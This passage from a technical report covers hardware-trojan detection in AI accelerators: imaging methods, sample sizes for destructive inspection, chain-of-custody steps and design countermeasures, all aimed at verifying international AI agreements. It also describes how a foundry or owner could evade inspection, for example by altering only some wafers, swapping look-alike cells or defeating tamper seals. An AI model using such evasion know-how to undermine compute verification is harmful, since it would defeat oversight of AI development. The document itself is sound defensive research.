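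An attacker who expects inspectors to examine only one block will put the implant in another. The inspectors could instead examine every circuit that handles firmware, hashes or counts, which might still be a small part of the die. They would need to understand the design well enough to know that they had found all of those circuits.

The full H100 design has 144 copies of its main computing unit, so inspectors can compare the copies with each other. Even without a layout file, this would expose an implant in a single copy, but not one that the foundry put into all of them.

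### Who supplies the layout file?

In their experiment, Puschner and colleagues assumed that the layout file was harmless and looked for changes made after the design left the designer. This suits a company that distrusts its foundry. The company has to use its own copy of the file, because a foundry that altered the file would hand over the altered version.

For a government that distrusts the designer, the comparison shows much less, because a trojan added during design is in the layout file too.

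A designer may also refuse to share the file because it describes the whole product. The 2023 experiment suggests that inspectors can manage with far less. The team's layouts, published in *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs* (2022), contain only the outline of each cell and an anonymous label for its type. Inspectors can still detect a cell that differs from others with the same label, because the templates come from pictures of the chip. But they cannot learn from such a file what the circuit does, so they could confirm that the chip matches the file without being able to judge whether the design itself is malicious.

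So someone has to examine the design as well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that international inspectors check chip designs for back doors and then confirm that a few randomly selected chips match those designs. The inspectors would also have to check the layout file, since a clean design in source code can acquire a trojan when software turns it into a layout. These checks would give a rival's experts access to some of the designer's most valuable secrets.

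Without a file, the inspectors have to reconstruct the circuit layer by layer and then recognise a malicious function in it, as Warnecke and colleagues describe. Software divides the image of each layer into wires, vias, gates and doped regions. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) reports that neural networks do this better than older methods, but that noise, uneven image quality and complex structures still cause errors. As its title suggests, the images needed to train such networks are scarce and often confidential.

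## Can a chip be imaged without destroying it?

Several methods can image the inside of a chip without stripping its layers, but nobody has publicly used one to find a few altered gates in a packaged accelerator and then put that accelerator into service. The sharpest X-ray images show pieces a few micrometres wide that researchers cut out of a chip. Infrared light and lasers can examine a chip on its circuit board, but in much less detail.

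Inspecting a chip with an electron microscope destroys it, and the accelerators that stay in service may differ from the one inspected. Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, point out that a foundry could pay for a second set of masks and alter only a small part of a batch. If a chip survives inspection, it can go into service itself, and the result applies to it as long as nobody swaps it afterwards. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, warns that a chip sent to a distant laboratory passes through many strangers' hands before it returns.

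### X-rays from a synchrotron

X-rays pass through silicon and metal, but no existing lens can focus them finely enough to resolve a modern transistor. Ptychography uses computation instead of a lens. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* and Levi and Aeppli (2022), in *The Naked Chip*, describe how it works:

1. A synchrotron, a building-sized machine that drives electrons around a ring, produces a coherent X-ray beam, in which the waves are in step as they are in a laser.
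2. The beam hits a small spot on the sample. The wires inside scatter the waves, which interfere with each other, and a detector several metres away records the pattern.
3. A motorised stage moves the sample by less than the width of the beam, so that neighbouring spots overlap.
4. An algorithm finds the structure that best fits all the recorded patterns.
5. The stage turns the sample and the scan starts again. Software combines the views from all angles into a three-dimensional image, much as a hospital CT scanner does.

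In 2017, *High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits* reported a resolution of 14.6 nanometres. The imaging itself does no damage, as Physics World noted, but preparing the sample destroyed the chip. The team bought a 22-nanometre Intel processor for about $50, removed its packaging and cut out a cylinder about 10 micrometres wide.

The same group reached a resolution of 4 nanometres in 2024 by taking many short exposures and correcting for a slight wobble in the beam. eeNews Europe's *4nm 3d chip x ray sets world record* identifies the sample as part of a commercial AMD processor. The researchers cut it out with an ion beam, and it was less than 5 micrometres across. According to Physics Today (2024), data collection took 40 hours. The die of an H100 has the area of about 41 million such samples, so scanning all of it at that speed would take about 190,000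 years. An upgrade to the synchrotron, due for completion in 2025, could in theory cut the 40 hours to one and the scan of the full die to about 4,700 years.

### Scanning a chip without cutting out a piece

The X-rays in these experiments penetrate only about 30 micrometres, so they cannot cross a die from edge to edge. In laminography, the researchers tilt the chip and rotate it in its own plane, so the beam takes a short path through it. USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024) gives the angle as 61 degrees from the perpendicular. In 2019 the team used this method to image a 16-nanometre chip at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres without cutting out a pillar.

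In *Chip Scan*, Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2020) report that scanning an area 40 micrometres in diameter at the highest resolution took 60 hours, and a coarse scan of a square 0.3 millimetres wide, at 500 nanometres, took 30 hours. At these rates, an H100 die would take about 4,400 years at high resolution and 31 years at low resolution. Levi and Aeppli write that mapping an entire processor takes "more than a day", but their own scan times imply far longer. The instrument can also reach an area of only 1.2 by 1.2 centimetres, and the H100 die is almost six times as large.

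Scanning a small region is more realistic. A million transistors at the H100's average density would take about 20 days. Holler and colleagues expect better X-ray sources and optics to raise the usable beam intensity by a factor of 10,000. If scan times fell in proportion, a square millimetre would take five hours and the whole die 160 days. But in 2025 Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues still wrote in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that such methods are too slow for large-scale chip inspection.

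Reconstructing the image can take longer than scanning the chip. In *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging*, researchers scanned a 25-by-93-micrometre piece of a chip in 12.5 hours. The first stage of the standard reconstruction then took 362 hours on eight GPUs. The paper proposes a neural network to shorten the reconstruction.

Laminography does less damage than cutting out a pillar, but it probably does not work on a packaged chip. In a die 0.3 millimetres thick, the tilted beam would have to cross 0.62 millimetres of silicon, about 20 times its penetration depth. If penetration depth has its usual meaning of the distance over which the beam falls to 37% of its strength, about one billionth of the X-rays would get through. An inspector would have to remove the die from its package and grind away most of its silicon. More energetic X-rays penetrate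 further, but they interact more weakly with fine structures.

Holler and colleagues treat radiation damage as a limit on image resolution, because a high dose deforms the sample. Neither they nor Levi and Aeppli report switching a chip on after a scan. "Non-destructive" here means that the chip stays in one piece and can be scanned again.

The team has tested the method on a simulated alteration, but not on a trojan. They replaced part of the lowest wiring layer in the layout file with a false pattern, and their software found the mismatch with the X-ray image of the unaltered chip. Puschner and colleagues' test with the electron microscope also used altered files. An added cell would probably show up because it needs wiring.

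The method might also reveal swaps between look-alike cells. Two cells with the same doping can have different functions only if their transistors are connected differently, and a complete three-dimensional image should show those connections. Nobody appears to have tried this, and the tilt makes it harder. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) notes that some viewing angles are always missing, which leaves the depth of features ambiguous even after 2,000 scans.

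Ordinary ptychography does not show dopants, according to Huang. Holler and colleagues suggest detecting them by X-ray fluorescence, in which each element emits X-rays at characteristic energies, but they do not demonstrate this on a chip.

### X-ray machines that fit in a laboratory

Synchrotrons are scarce, so a laboratory machine would be more practical for inspectors. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes one that can image 160-nanometre features in a chip. Most commercial machines resolve only 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, and according to the paper, the industry has no great option for fast, non-destructive imaging below 500 nanometres in its own laboratories. Laboratory machines could reveal a wrong or extra die in a package, but not a gate added to a modern chip.

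*A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* (Levine, Alpert and colleagues, 2023) describes an instrument in which an electron beam strikes a layer of platinum and produces X-rays in a spot 100 nanometres wide. The researchers imaged part of a 130-nanometre circuit without cutting it out, but they had to make the platinum layer on the circuit's own wafer. *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022) describes a related instrument and says that the chip stops working during preparation. It still calls the approach non-destructive because the measurement can be repeated.

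### Infrared photographs through the back of the die

Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent at infrared wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres. Ordinary camera sensors can still detect light in this range, although manufacturers add a filter to block it. Huang removed the filter and lit the backs of chips with 1,070-nanometre lamps. The light passed through the silicon, reflected off the lowest metal layer and returned to the camera. The process did not damage the chips, which were already on circuit boards.

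The sharpest of these photographs has pixels 1.13 micrometres wide, which is close to the limit for this wavelength. A logic gate in a 28-nanometre process is about 0.8 micrometres tall, so the images show blocks of circuitry but not individual gates. Huang could count memory blocks and estimate their size to within a few rows or columns. On an H100, one pixel would cover about 125 transistors, so a trojan of ten simple gates, which has about 40, could fit inside it.

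Infrared photography is a good check for a swapped die. An inspector with a reference photograph could recognise an older or cheaper model under a false label within minutes. The images would not distinguish between two dies of the same design or show look-alike swaps or dopant changes. Huang published sample images of a touchscreen controller and a 55-nanometre processor but did not test the method on a trojan.

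Huang proposes, but has not tested, combining the photographs with a self-test that mixes data from normal operation into its checksum. A trojan that faked the right answer would have to store this data, which would take an extra flip-flop and several gates for each bit. Huang estimates that at 28 nanometres, storing a few bits would make the trojan large enough to change the photograph, though smaller processes would need more bits. Like R2D2, the self-test has to be part of the design, so it gives little assurance to a government that distrusts the designer.

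### Reading dormant circuits with a laser

Laser logic state imaging shows which transistors are on. The operator stops the chip's clock and makes the supply voltage rise and fall slightly, about 80,000 times a second. This changes the number of mobile charges in each transistor, which changes how much laser light it reflects. Transistors that are on respond differently from those that are off. Because the supply voltage affects the whole circuit, a trojan can show up even if it hasn't been triggered.

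*Trojan Awakener* tested this on three programmable chips, made in 28- and 20-nanometre processes. Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik imaged a clean design, loaded and imaged an altered one, and subtracted one image from the other. On one of the 28-nanometre chips, they detected a trojan with six extra gates and another with a counter. On all three, they could also detect changes to the settings of a single lookup table.

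These trojans were stand-ins for altered silicon, because loading a new configuration leaves the silicon unchanged. On a chip with fixed circuits, the inspector would have to compare the image with the layout file or with a golden chip in the same state. The researchers also expect the method to reveal A2's capacitors but, as with dopant trojans, they could not test this. They say it can miss changes that affect only the metal layers.

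The method might also expose swaps between look-alike cells. Swapping an XOR cell for an XNOR cell would reverse the states of the transistors it drives. An inspector who knew the correct state of every gate at the moment the clock stopped could notice the difference. Nobody appears to have tried the method on look-alike cells.

The laser spot was about 1 micrometre wide and would cover roughly 80 transistors on an H100. A special lens can sharpen the resolution to 250 nanometres, and Intel has read single inverters on a 14-nanometre test chip. At 3.3 milliseconds per pixel, a typical setting in the experiment, and with one pixel every 250 nanometres, imaging a square millimetre would take about 15 hours and imaging an H100 die about 500 days. The microscope costs roughly a million dollars, according to Huang.

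The chip survives, but the board has to be modified. The researchers removed capacitors that smooth the supply voltage, and on two of the boards they replaced the voltage regulator. One chip had a lid, which they pried off with a knife after cooling the device in a household freezer. They did not have to thin the silicon. A manufacturer could make inspection easier by adding switches that disconnect the capacitors.

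The owner of an accelerator might also object that an inspector who images its root of trust while the device key is loaded could copy the key. Researchers have used the same technique to read a secret key from a microcontroller's memory.

### Magnetic images from a diamond

Electric currents create magnetic fields, and a quantum diamond microscope maps these fields above a chip. The microscope's diamond contains many defects, each with a nitrogen atom next to a missing carbon atom. Under a green laser the defects glow red, and the glow dims at microwave frequencies that depend on the local magnetic field. A camera records the whole pattern at once. Most of the magnetic field comes from the power wires in the chip's top metal layer, so extra circuitry can appear as extra current.

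Ashok and colleagues opened a programmable chip's package and placed such a diamond on the chip. They took 80 images of each design. Each image took one to five minutes and covered 3.7 by 3.7 millimetres, with pixels about 6 micrometres wide. A neural network then sorted the images into groups without labels showing which came from altered designs. For a standard set of trojans, it classified 87% of the images correctly, with 3% false positives and 2% false negatives, and set the rest aside as noise.

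The paper gives the smallest detectable trigger as 0.5% of the circuit's logic, but that trigger lay outside the area under the diamond, and the researchers left its trojan out of the average. The next smallest trigger was 1.9%. In a separate test with smaller triggers, the network grouped 37% of the images from altered designs with the clean ones. Even a 0.5% trigger would be about 400 million transistors on an H100, or 5,000 in a root of trust with a million.

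The researchers modelled the trojans by reprogramming the chip and left tests across several chips for future work. Their results therefore do not show whether a trojan would stand out from the normal variation between chips, which is the main difficulty with electrical fingerprints. They also excluded analog trojans, dopant changes and minor wiring changes.

### Obstacles in a packaged accelerator

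None of these experiments used an AI accelerator, whose packaging would cause problems that the test chips did not. Infrared light cannot pass through the cooler, which presses on the back of the die either directly or through a metal lid that also blocks infrared. An inspector has to remove the cooler and any lid without cracking a very large die.

Without its cooler, the accelerator cannot run at full power. Laser imaging is done with the clock stopped, which removes most of the heat, although the transistors still leak current. Magnetic imaging needs the circuit to be operating while the diamond sits in the cooler's place. Most chips today also come in flip-chip packages, where the top metal layer faces the circuit board. The diamond would have to sit on the other side, and the full thickness of silicon between it and the circuit would blur the image.

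An H100's smoothing capacitors might suppress the voltage changes that laser imaging depends on. The chip draws 700 watts at around one volt, so its power supply has to deliver hundreds of amperes, which takes far more capacitors than a small programmable chip needs. Some of them are inside the package. Krachenfels and colleagues left the capacitors inside their chips' packages alone because nobody had documented what removing them would do.

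The H100's memory stacks sit beside the GPU die, so they do not block a camera pointed at the back of the die. They are a bigger obstacle for X-rays, because the die and the memory share a silicon base on top of a circuit board. An inspector would have to detach the die to get a clear path through it, and probably could not reattach it. If designers stack memory directly on top of the computing die, the memory could block light as well.

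Chipmakers are also starting to move power wiring to the back of the die. This puts metal between the transistors and the camera or laser, so neither infrared photography nor laser imaging would work in its present form. An electron microscope working from the back would also reach this metal before the transistors. X-rays can pass through thin metal layers, but the software would have to separate more layers. Magnetic imaging might benefit, because the power wires that produce most of its signal would be closer to the diamond.

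### Methods compared by type of trojan

The table includes the electron microscope for comparison. A "swapped die" means a die of a different design. Where nobody has run a test, the entries are inferred from resolution and physics.

| Method | Added cell | Look-alike swap | Dopant change | Swapped die | Test of trojan detection | Chip afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope, from the back | Yes | Often missed | Only with passive voltage contrast | Yes | Altered layout files, unaltered chips | Destroyed |
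| Synchrotron X-rays | Probably | Possibly | Not demonstrated | Yes | Altered layout file, unaltered chip | Cut up, or out of its package and probably thinned |
| Laboratory X-rays | Not on a modern chip | No | No | Yes | None | Depends on the machine |
| Infrared photography | Only large additions | No | No | Yes | None | Works |
| Laser logic state imaging | Yes, on programmable chips | Possibly | Possibly | Yes | Stand-ins on programmable chips | Works, once the board is restored |
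| Quantum diamond microscope | Only large additions | Very unlikely | Not tested | Probably | Stand-ins on a programmable chip | Works, with its package opened |

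## How many chips must be inspected, and how should they be chosen?

Inspection under an electron microscope destroys the chip, so a verifier can examine only a sample and must judge the rest from it. One chip is enough if the foundry altered all of them. In a stock of 10,000, the verifier must inspect about 300 if 100 are altered, and 9,500 if only one is. With these sample sizes, the chance of missing the change is about 5%, provided that inspecting an altered chip always reveals the alteration.

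### The chance of drawing only clean chips

Suppose a stock of 10,000 contains 100 altered chips. The first chip drawn at random is clean with probability 9,900/10,000. If it is, 9,899 of the remaining 9,999 are clean, and so on. Multiplying one such fraction for each chip drawn gives the chance that the whole sample is clean. For a stock of N chips with M altered and a sample of n, this is

P = C(N − M, n) / C(N, n)

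where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. *Optimal acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (2019), a paper on testing measuring instruments, gives a more general formula that tolerates some defects, and this is the case where it tolerates none. With 294 chips, P falls just below 5%.

The inspection may also overlook an altered chip. If it detects one with probability d, a sample with k altered chips passes with probability (1 − d)^k, and the exact answer averages this over every possible k. A simpler approximation is

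P ≈ (1 − fd)^n

where f is the altered share, M/N. Each draw exposes an altered chip with probability f × d, so n draws all fail to do so with probability (1 − fd)^n.

Puschner and colleagues at first found only three of the six replaced cells on their 28-nanometre chip, so d = 0.5 is a reasonable cautious value for a change to one cell. With that value and 100 altered chips, the approximation gives a sample of 598, and the exact calculation gives 589. The approximation is slightly too high because it assumes the verifier can draw the same chip twice. With one altered chip and perfect detection it fails, giving a sample of almost 30,000 chips from a stock of 10,000.

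The table gives exact sample sizes for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip in a stock of 10,000.

| Altered chips | Sample if inspection always detects them | Sample if inspection detects half |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 29 | 59 |
| 100 | 294 | 589 |
| 10 | 2,588 | 5,177 |
| 1 | 9,500 | Impossible |

The last column assumes that the inspectors have an independent 50% chance of spotting the change in each altered chip. This is plausible if they miss changes because of dust or noise, which differ from one chip to the next. But if the attacker swapped two cells that look the same in the images, d is zero, and the inspectors will miss the change however many chips they examine. If half of all possible changes are invisible in this way, even destroying the whole stock to inspect it gives only a 50% chance of finding the change.

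### What a clean sample says about the chips that remain

"95% confidence" here means that if 100 or more chips were altered, the sample would expose at least one of them at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that the stock is 95% likely to be clean. To calculate that probability, the verifier also has to estimate how likely tampering was before the inspection.

Bernburg and Klauenberg (2025), in *Plans for Acceptance Sampling by Attributes When Observations Are Destructive*, also point out that the usual formula concerns the whole lot, but after a destructive test the buyer has only the untested items. ISO 2859-2, the international standard for isolated lots, ignores this difference, which matters for small lots.

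In the worst case examined, a buyer who wants less than 2% of the items to be bad tests 50 items from a lot of 90 and finds nothing wrong. Forty items remain, so a single bad one would make 2.5% of them bad. If every number of bad items from 0 to 90 was equally likely beforehand, the chance that all 40 are good is 51/91, or 56%. The buyer therefore has a 44% chance of keeping an unsatisfactory lot, although the standard aims to limit that risk to about 10%.

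For a large stock of accelerators, the correction is negligible. On the same assumption about prior likelihood, if 294 chips sampled from 10,000 are all clean, there is a 4.9% chance that 100 or more of the remaining chips are altered. A data centre with only a few dozen of some component, such as a network switch, would need the corrected calculation.

The number of altered chips matters more than their share. *TPAD* (2015), a proposal for chips that check themselves for trojans, calculates how many chips a tester must destroy for a 99% chance of finding an altered one. If 0.05% of the chips are altered, the tester must destroy 8% of a batch of 100,000 but 58% of a batch of 10,000 (8.8% and 60% by the formula above). The larger batch contains 50 altered chips and the smaller one only five, so a verifier who splits a stock into small batches and clears each one separately must destroy far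 more chips.

### Changes to a mask, a wafer or a single chip

A changed mask alters every die it prints. If the foundry used a single set of masks for the whole stock, the verifier needs to inspect only one die, or a few to allow for dust and damage.

A foundry that expects inspections can alter only some of the wafers, using the second set of masks that Ashok and colleagues warn about. It doesn't need to record which chips it altered, because the attacker can later send the trigger to all the chips and only the altered ones will respond. An owner of accelerators could also find the altered chips by sending the trigger.

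Such an attacker has to print whole wafers, so it cannot alter only a few chips. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has the area of about 87 H100 dies, though some of that is lost at the edge and to defects. If one altered wafer yielded 60 working chips and all of them entered a stock of 10,000, the verifier would need a sample of about 490. The foundry could reduce the number of altered chips in the stock by scrapping some of them or sending them to other customers.

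Someone who swaps chips after delivery can replace just one. Random sampling is nearly useless against a single swap, and a sample drawn before the swap cannot reveal it. The verifier has to guard the chips or inspect them with a method that leaves them working. Dorschel and colleagues describe current practice as ranging from harmless imaging of every device to destructive analysis of a small random sample. Laboratories that look for counterfeits often combine the two. An example test plan from CALCE (2022), a research centre at the University of Maryland, includes a general visual inspection of the full lot and a detailed one of a sample. For accelerators, the verifier could photograph every chip in infrared to rule out dies of a different design, and use the microscope to look for smaller changes in a few.

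### How many altered chips matter

A verifier doesn't always need to be able to catch a lone altered chip. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sets the goal as checking that "not many" of the declared AI chips lack the features an agreement requires. If the agreement limits large training runs, one altered chip among 10,000 hides only 0.01% of the computing power, while 1,000 hide 10%. The verifier can decide how much hidden computing power would be dangerous and choose the sample size to match. If the threshold is 1,000 altered chips, a random sample of 29 has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

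This reasoning fails if a single altered chip can do serious harm, for example by leaking a model's weights or falsifying the reports of other chips. The verifier should then treat the few chips placed where they could do such harm as a separate group and guard or replace them, because sampling can't rule out a single altered chip.

The required confidence also depends on what the cheater stands to lose. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on verifying AI agreements between rival states, applies a rule from cryptography that cheating is deterred when the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If the loss is more than four times the gain, a 25% chance of detection is enough. With 100 altered chips in 10,000 and perfect inspection, a 25% chance requires inspecting 29 chips, compared with 294 for a 95% chance.

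An altered chip also stays altered, so each new sample raises the chance of finding one. A verifier who inspects 29 chips every three months reaches 294 after about two and a half years. But this helps only if the agreement can survive a violation that long, and chips altered partway through have had fewer chances to be selected. Deterrence is also weaker if the accused state can plausibly blame a defect or the inspectors.

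### A thousand years at the microscope

Imaging one H100 die at the pace of Puschner and colleagues' laboratory microscope would take about three and a half years, so imaging 294 dies would take about 1,000 microscope-years, or a decade with a hundred microscopes. If inspection detects only half of the altered chips, inspectors would need to image 589 dies, which would take about 2,050 microscope-years.

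The table compares this with using the faster 91-beam microscope and with imaging only a one-square-millimetre block, such as the root of trust and the circuits around it. The "fine" rows allow for the H100's smaller features. All figures are for 294 chips and exclude the work of preparing them.

| Area imaged on each chip | Laboratory microscope | 91-beam microscope |
|---|---|---|
| Whole die | 1,000 years | 294 days |
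| Whole die, fine | 7,600 years | 6 years |
| One square millimetre | 1.3 years | 9 hours |
| One square millimetre, fine | 9 years | 65 hours |

Inspecting a single 1 mm² block instead of the whole 814 mm² die cuts the imaging time by a factor of 814. But the inspection would miss an implant anywhere else on the die, so d falls to zero for those implants.

If the verifier imaged a random square millimetre of each chip, an attacker could not predict which area would be inspected, but the image would cover the altered spot on only one altered chip in 814, on average. With 1% of the chips altered, the approximation gives a required sample of about 244,000 chips, far more than the stock contains.

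A better compromise is to image a few dies completely and only one block on many others. If detection is perfect, imaging five whole dies gives a 97% chance of catching any change present in at least half the stock, wherever it is on the die. This would take about 38 days on the 91-beam microscope at the fine setting. The block images can then catch changes to the root of trust that are present in as few as 1% of the chips. A change outside the block that affects only a small part of the stock would probably go undetected.

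### From random draw to inspection

The formulas assume that every chip in the stock is equally likely to be drawn and that the chip on the microscope is the one that was drawn. The following procedure is meant to make both true:

1. **Register the stock.** The owner lists every chip, its location and the public half of its device key. An owner who keeps altered chips off the list escapes the sample altogether. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that firms document each transfer and storage of AI chip components, which could reveal missing ones if the records are honest.
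2. **Draw after delivery.** A maker who knows in advance which chips will go to the laboratory can make sure that those are clean. Neither side should control the draw, so each can choose a secret number, send the other its hash, and then reveal the number. The sum of the two numbers selects the chips. A side that dislikes the result might refuse to reveal its number, so the agreement has to count refusal as a violation.
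3. **Take custody at once.** The verifier's staff remove the selected chips, seal them and travel with them. If the owner has even an hour alone with the chips after the draw, it can exchange altered ones for clean spares.
4. **Check identities before opening.** In the laboratory, each chip signs a fresh random number with its registered key. This exposes a simple exchange, but not one where the owner has put a copy of the key into a clean chip.
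5. **Inspect.** A careless inspector may pass chips without examining them properly, and a dishonest one may lie. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, notes from a workshop on this problem, suggests secretly including some chips that are known to be altered. This requires the manufacturer to make them, and someone could later misuse them.
6. **Guard the remaining chips.** The result describes the stock on the day of the draw. An owner who gains access afterwards can replace or modify chips that the sample appeared to clear.

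Seals are the weakest part of this chain. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, studied hundreds of seals over 15 years, from simple mechanical seals to electronic ones, with prices differing by a factor of 10,000. The team defeated all of them quickly with readily available tools. A seal only records access, and an attacker who can open and restore it leaves no record. The working draft on mutually trusted chips therefore treats seals as one layer of defence and relies mainly on physical monitoring and randomly sampled inspections.

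Arms-control researchers at the same laboratory studied a similar procedure for radiation detectors, in which inspectors use one randomly chosen copy and take another apart. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warn in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that inspectors must be sure neither copy has changed since it was selected. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) add in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that the practical side of random selection is not well understood, and that custody can become cumbersome and expensive. Custody is even harder for accelerators, because a data centre has thousands of them and its owner needs regular access for repairs.

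Flashbots' *ZTEE*, a proposal for chip supply chains that outsiders can verify, adds a second draw that assigns the remaining chips to buyers at random, so a maker cannot direct an altered chip to a chosen customer. This protects independent buyers, but it does little when one state makes and owns all the chips. Having a buyer purchase and inspect spare chips isn't enough either, according to the workshop notes, because the buyer must also convince other parties and may be colluding with the manufacturer.

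### Evidence from a destroyed chip

If the inspectors find an implant, they have to prove it came from the chip they drew. Flashbots notes that the images contain nothing that ties them to a particular chip, and by then the chip can no longer sign with its key. A dishonest verifier could present images of a different die to frame the manufacturer, and a guilty manufacturer could falsely claim to have been framed this way.

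The workshop notes suggest carrying out the analysis in public, like a recount of votes, or marking the silicon so that a partly destroyed chip remains identifiable, but they do not give a complete protocol. If both sides are present from the selection of the chips to the last image, neither could easily substitute a die unnoticed. If the implant is in a mask, the two sides can also open another die from the same production run and look for it in the same place. This second check is not possible if someone altered only one chip.

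## How can chips and inspections be arranged so that rivals need less trust?

Designers can build chips that are easier to inspect, and rival states can move the checking onto hardware that both have examined. The cheapest measures protect an honest designer from a dishonest foundry. A state that also suspects the designer needs an arrangement that doesn't depend on the accelerator's circuits, and the proposals for one are mostly untested.

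### Leaving look-alike cells out of the design

Some standard cells have their vias in the same places but compute opposite results, so a foundry can swap them without an inspector noticing. Dorschel and colleagues therefore set their design software to avoid the nine cell types that make up the five indistinguishable pairs in their 28-nanometre library. Each type comes in eight variants, so this excluded 72 cells. The software can build the same logic from other cells. For example, a NAND gate with its two inputs joined works as an inverter. The overhead was 0.013% in area, 0.047% in timing and 0.022% in power.

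The foundry can still put a barred cell into the layout, but the swap shows up in the images because the barred cell looks different from every cell it could replace. Flip-flops, which a designer can't easily do without, posed little risk in the four libraries studied. A designer has to examine each library only once, using either pictures of a chip or the library's own record of where the vias lie. Dorschel and colleagues also want library makers to adopt a rule that no two cell types share a via pattern.

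The measure works only against swapping one cell for another from the same library. A foundry could draw a new cell with the old cell's vias and a different function, or leave the cell alone and change its doping. Dorschel and colleagues exclude such attackers, and write that no practical defence exists against a foundry that can do anything. They also predict that smaller cells in newer processes will look more alike and that a designer will have to give up more of them, which could raise the overhead.

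### Filling and locking the layout

A designer who leaves no empty space on a chip makes it harder to add a circuit. Filling the space with filler cells doesn't stop a foundry from adding one. Self-test circuits can be used instead, but *TroLLoc* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that they need complete test coverage, which is very hard to achieve on a large chip.

They instead fill the space with logic locking, which hides what a circuit does behind a secret key that a trusted party loads after manufacture. For example, a designer who needs an AND gate can follow an AND gate with an XOR gate whose other input is a key bit of 0, which leaves the result unchanged. The designer can also use a NAND gate and a key bit of 1, which makes the XOR gate invert the NAND result. The foundry sees the gates but not the key bit, so it cannot tell whether the circuit computes AND or NAND.

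TroLLoc first locks the flip-flops that hold sensitive values. It then locks other cells until the layout is nearly full, favouring those that drive wires that rarely switch, which attackers like to use as triggers. On 12 test circuits, this raised the share of the area covered by cells from 49–86% to 94–99%, and total power rose by about 18%. A machine-learning attack that had recovered most key bits of an older locking scheme did no better than random guessing on ten of the circuits.

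Wang and colleagues then tried to insert nine trojans into two of the circuits, using the same kind of design-software commands as Perez and Pagliarini. The better of two versions of TroLLoc made insertion harder for eight of the trojans and impractical for six. "Impractical" here means that even the best attempt broke more than 25 manufacturing rules or missed the timing targets by a wide margin. The other three trojans could still be inserted with a manageable number of faults.

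The tests covered only trojans made of ordinary standard cells, which leaves out A2 because it uses a hidden capacitor. A2 can fit into as few as 20 of the small slots that hold cells, and the hardened layout with the least free space still had 185 free slots. The researchers also assume that the foundry has no working chip on which to test its guesses about the key. That is true when a foundry makes the first masks, but an accelerator may stay in production for years, and the foundry could buy one from an early batch.

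Locking is also awkward between rivals because it hides what the circuit does from inspectors who lack the key, as well as from the foundry. If the designer gives the inspectors the key, they still have to trust that every chip received that key and no other.

### Dividing manufacture between two factories

In split manufacturing, an advanced foundry makes the transistors and the lowest wiring layers, and a second factory that the designer trusts adds the upper layers. The second factory can use older equipment because the upper wires are wider. The first foundry never sees how the upper wires connect the cells, so it has trouble finding a target such as the privilege bit.

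The positions of the cells reveal many of the missing connections, because design software places connected cells close together to keep wires short. Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri (2013), in *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?*, used this pattern to correctly guess 96% of the missing connections in a set of test circuits. A designer can scatter the cells to mislead the foundry, but this makes the wires longer and the chip slower.

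The method also needs a factory that the verifier trusts. If the second factory belongs to the state under inspection, the split protects that state from its supplier but gives the verifier no assurance.

### An open design and the chip that was built

Two projects publish complete designs for a root of trust. Google and partners launched OpenTitan in 2019 as a design for a separate security chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started in 2022, is a block that companies can build into their own processors and accelerators. Anyone can search these designs for back doors, which is impossible with the internals of an H100. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) names both projects as possible foundations for hardware that rival states could share.

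Aarne and Petrie doubt that publication alone would satisfy a suspicious state. Observers have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting subtle weaknesses in two published encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that rivals design the sensitive parts together and justify every choice to each other, since a choice without a good technical reason would stand out.

Even a flawless open design doesn't prove what the foundry made. OpenTitan's main processor is Ibex, which Dorschel and colleagues altered with two or three cell swaps. The altered and clean layouts come from the same public source code. OpenTitan runs two copies of Ibex and compares them, which would expose a back door in only one copy, but a foundry could make the same swaps in both.

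To rely on an open root of trust, a verifier has to establish four things:

1. The source code contains no back door.
2. The layout file implements that source code and nothing else.
3. The finished chip matches the layout file.
4. The rest of the chip really depends on the root of trust.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists comparing a scanned layout with its source code as an open research problem. A verifier could try to regenerate the layout by rerunning the design software, but the result may differ each time, and a run for a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. The researchers also warn that an open root of trust could be a decoy. An accelerator might contain a perfect copy of Caliptra that measures approved firmware while the computing units run something else.

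### What nuclear inspectors did about shared equipment

Arms-control experts have worked on a similar problem for decades. An inspector who wants to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead can measure its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal secrets of the weapon's design. The two sides therefore use an information barrier, a device that analyses the measurement internally and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. Whoever was last alone with the device could have altered it, so the host worries that it will leak the measurement, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to pass anything.

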